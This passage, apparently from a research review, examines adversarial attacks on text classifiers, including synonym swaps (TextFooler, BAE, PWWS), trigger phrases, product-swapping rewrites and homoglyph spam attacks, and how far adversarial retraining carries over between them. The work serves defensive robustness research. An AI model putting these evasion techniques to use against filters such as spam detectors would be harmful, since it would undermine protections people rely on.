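On IMDB, every unseen attack became clearly weaker. If the rates cover only reviews that BERT labelled correctly at first, accuracy under TextFooler rose from about 14% to 32%. Clean accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.5%. But on Movie Reviews, the success rates of three of the four unseen attacks fell by less than two points. Movie Reviews is more relevant to trigger retraining because its single sentences come from the same source as SST. It has less than half as many training texts as IMDB, and a single sentence gives the classifier few other words to rely on when an attack changes one.

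Yoo and Qi also tested the retrained BERT on 1,000 saved texts that had fooled the ordinary BERT. On IMDB, it classified 94.0% of the saved TextFooler texts correctly, even though new TextFooler attacks succeeded 66.0% of the time. As in the experiment by Si and colleagues, testing on saved texts made the model look much more robust than it was.

Another version of the training used replacement words that BERT guessed from context. On Yelp, this lowered the success rate of BAE, which chooses words the same way, from 37.8% to 31.3%, but raised TextFooler's from 55.9% to 67.7%. Yoo and Qi point out that words guessed from context often change a sentence's meaning, since "terrible" fits most sentences where "wonderful" does, so the original label may no longer be correct.

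The attacks used for testing have the same flaw. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) used human ratings of individual word swaps and a probability calculation to estimate that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning. A change in meaning doesn't always reverse the sentiment, but in some of the attacks that still count as successes against a retrained classifier, the classifier's answer is probably correct.

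In *CAT-Gen*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared word swaps with an attack that rewrites the whole review. The attack uses a text generator to turn a review of one product, such as a knife, into a review of another, such as a phone case, and keeps the version that most misleads the classifier. They trained a convolutional network on short Amazon reviews, with and without attacked texts, and measured its accuracy on 1,000 saved texts from each attack.

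| Attacked texts in training | Clean reviews | TextFooler | A second synonym attack | Rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 49.3% |
| TextFooler | 92.7% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 52.7% |
| Second synonym attack | 92.2% | 86.4% | 94.6% | 51.2% |
| Rewritten reviews | 92.4% | 84.4% | 83.4% | 92.5% |

Training on TextFooler removed a third of the errors on the other synonym attack but few of the errors on rewritten reviews. Training on rewritten reviews worked very well against other rewritten reviews but made almost no difference against word swaps.

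The top row shows the problem with saved texts again. The original network got every one of the TextFooler texts wrong, but retraining it with no attacked texts raised accuracy on them to 84.7%. Adding TextFooler texts to the training data raised it by only another 4.8 points. Some rewritten reviews may also no longer match their original label. In one printed example, a satisfied customer's "only switched because" became "only problem because".

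### What the attacks have in common

In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for the transfer between word swaps. They ran six such attacks on three networks, using IMDB reviews and news articles, and counted how often each pair of neighbouring words occurred in the training data. In 93.5% of the attacked texts, the average count was lower than in the original. One attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning" in "will be impressed by this tired retread". "Stunning" is the more common word in the training data, but "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occur there.

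They then trained classifiers on mixtures of synonyms, adjusting each mixture either to raise the classifier's loss or to produce rarer word pairs. Training on the mixtures that raised the loss lifted the LSTM's accuracy on attacked IMDB reviews from 8.2% to 73.5% under TextFooler and from 2.4% to 72.4% under PWWS, while its accuracy on clean reviews fell from 87.4% to 83.5%. Training on rarer word pairs worked about as well, averaging 69.3% across three networks and three attacks, compared with 68.2% for the loss-based method. Much of what the classifiers learned may therefore have been how to handle unfamiliar word pairs.

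This transfer is much stronger than on Yoo and Qi's datasets, but Lu and colleagues used the same list of permitted synonyms for training and for all three attacks. The attacks differed only in how they searched the list, so a classifier that has learned to treat the listed synonyms alike is prepared to resist all three. In Yoo and Qi's tests, PWWS and PSO drew on dictionaries that the training had not used.

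Triggers such as "zoning tapping fiennes" also create rare word pairs, so training on word swaps could help a little against them. It would probably help less against "bad bad bad", which relies on a common word with a strong meaning. Conversely, a classifier that learns to ignore whatever comes before the review is no better protected against a word swapped inside the review.

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, found limited transfer between character attacks. They retrained a BERT spam detector on messages with inserted letters or invisible characters, then tested it on seven other attacks. On five attacks that edit letters or words, its accuracy was at most 2.3 points lower than that of a detector trained on all the attacks. On homoglyphs, which replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, its accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 99.5% for the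 other detector.

Salman and colleagues conclude that retraining protects only against attacks of the same class. But the detector already scored at least 94% on all five letter and word attacks before retraining, so it had little room to improve. Its largest improvement was on homoglyphs, where it started at 41.3% and closed about two thirds of the gap. Transfer is also easier in this task than it would be with sentiment, because all the added training texts were spam and the detector could learn that strange characters mean spam. An attacked film review may be positive or negative.

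### When two kinds of protection conflict

Resistance to one attack can also make another one easier. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for a simple artificial task. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature $x_0$ equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, drawn from a normal distribution whose average is only slightly on the label's side:

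$$x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1)$$

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.03. Their total is around $+300$ for a positive example and $-300$ for a negative one, with a typical variation of 100, so its sign almost always matches the label. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can reverse the total but barely change the strong feature. If the attacker is instead limited to changes that add up to 2, they can flip the strong feature, but spending the same changes on the weak features shifts the total by at most 2.

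An input with a strong feature of $+1$ and weak features that add up to about $-300$ could be a positive example after many tiny changes or a negative example after one large change. The input is the same in both cases, so a classifier that gets one right must get the other wrong. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

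The choice may be less stark on real data. In the image experiments, training against several attacks at once usually lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points compared with training against each one separately. One network that recognises handwritten digits seemed to resist three kinds of attack, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that use no gradients.

The toy classifier that adds up word weights shows how the same conflict could arise with reviews. Suppose a positive review contains "captivating", with a weight of $+2.0$, and milder words that add up to $+1.0$. A word-swapping attack can lower the milder words by 1.5 in total, but the weakest permitted synonym of "captivating" still weighs $+1.5$, so the attacked review scores $+1.0$ and stays positive. Now suppose that retraining on triggers has reduced the weights of "captivating" and its synonyms to zero, because they kept appearing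 in front of negative reviews. The untouched review now scores only $+1.0$, and the same swaps lower it to $-0.5$, so the retraining that made the classifier harder to fool with triggers has also made it easier to fool with synonyms.

A developer can train on several attack families together. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) did this with sentiment classifiers for Bangla, using paraphrases, translation into English and back, and word swaps. The combined training lowered the success of every attack tested, but all the attack families were in the training data, so the result does not show protection against an unfamiliar one. Combined training left the reranker of Tamber and colleagues only slightly less robust than specialised training did. It resisted insertions almost as well as the specialised model, and token swaps took 151 steps to fool it, compared with 178 for the model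 trained on token swaps alone.

A classifier that resists each kind of attack separately may still fail when an attacker mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh found that a small rotation of an image combined with faint noise could reduce accuracy more than either change at full strength. An attacker could similarly put one trigger word in front of a film review and swap two words inside it, so a test of combined training should include such mixtures.
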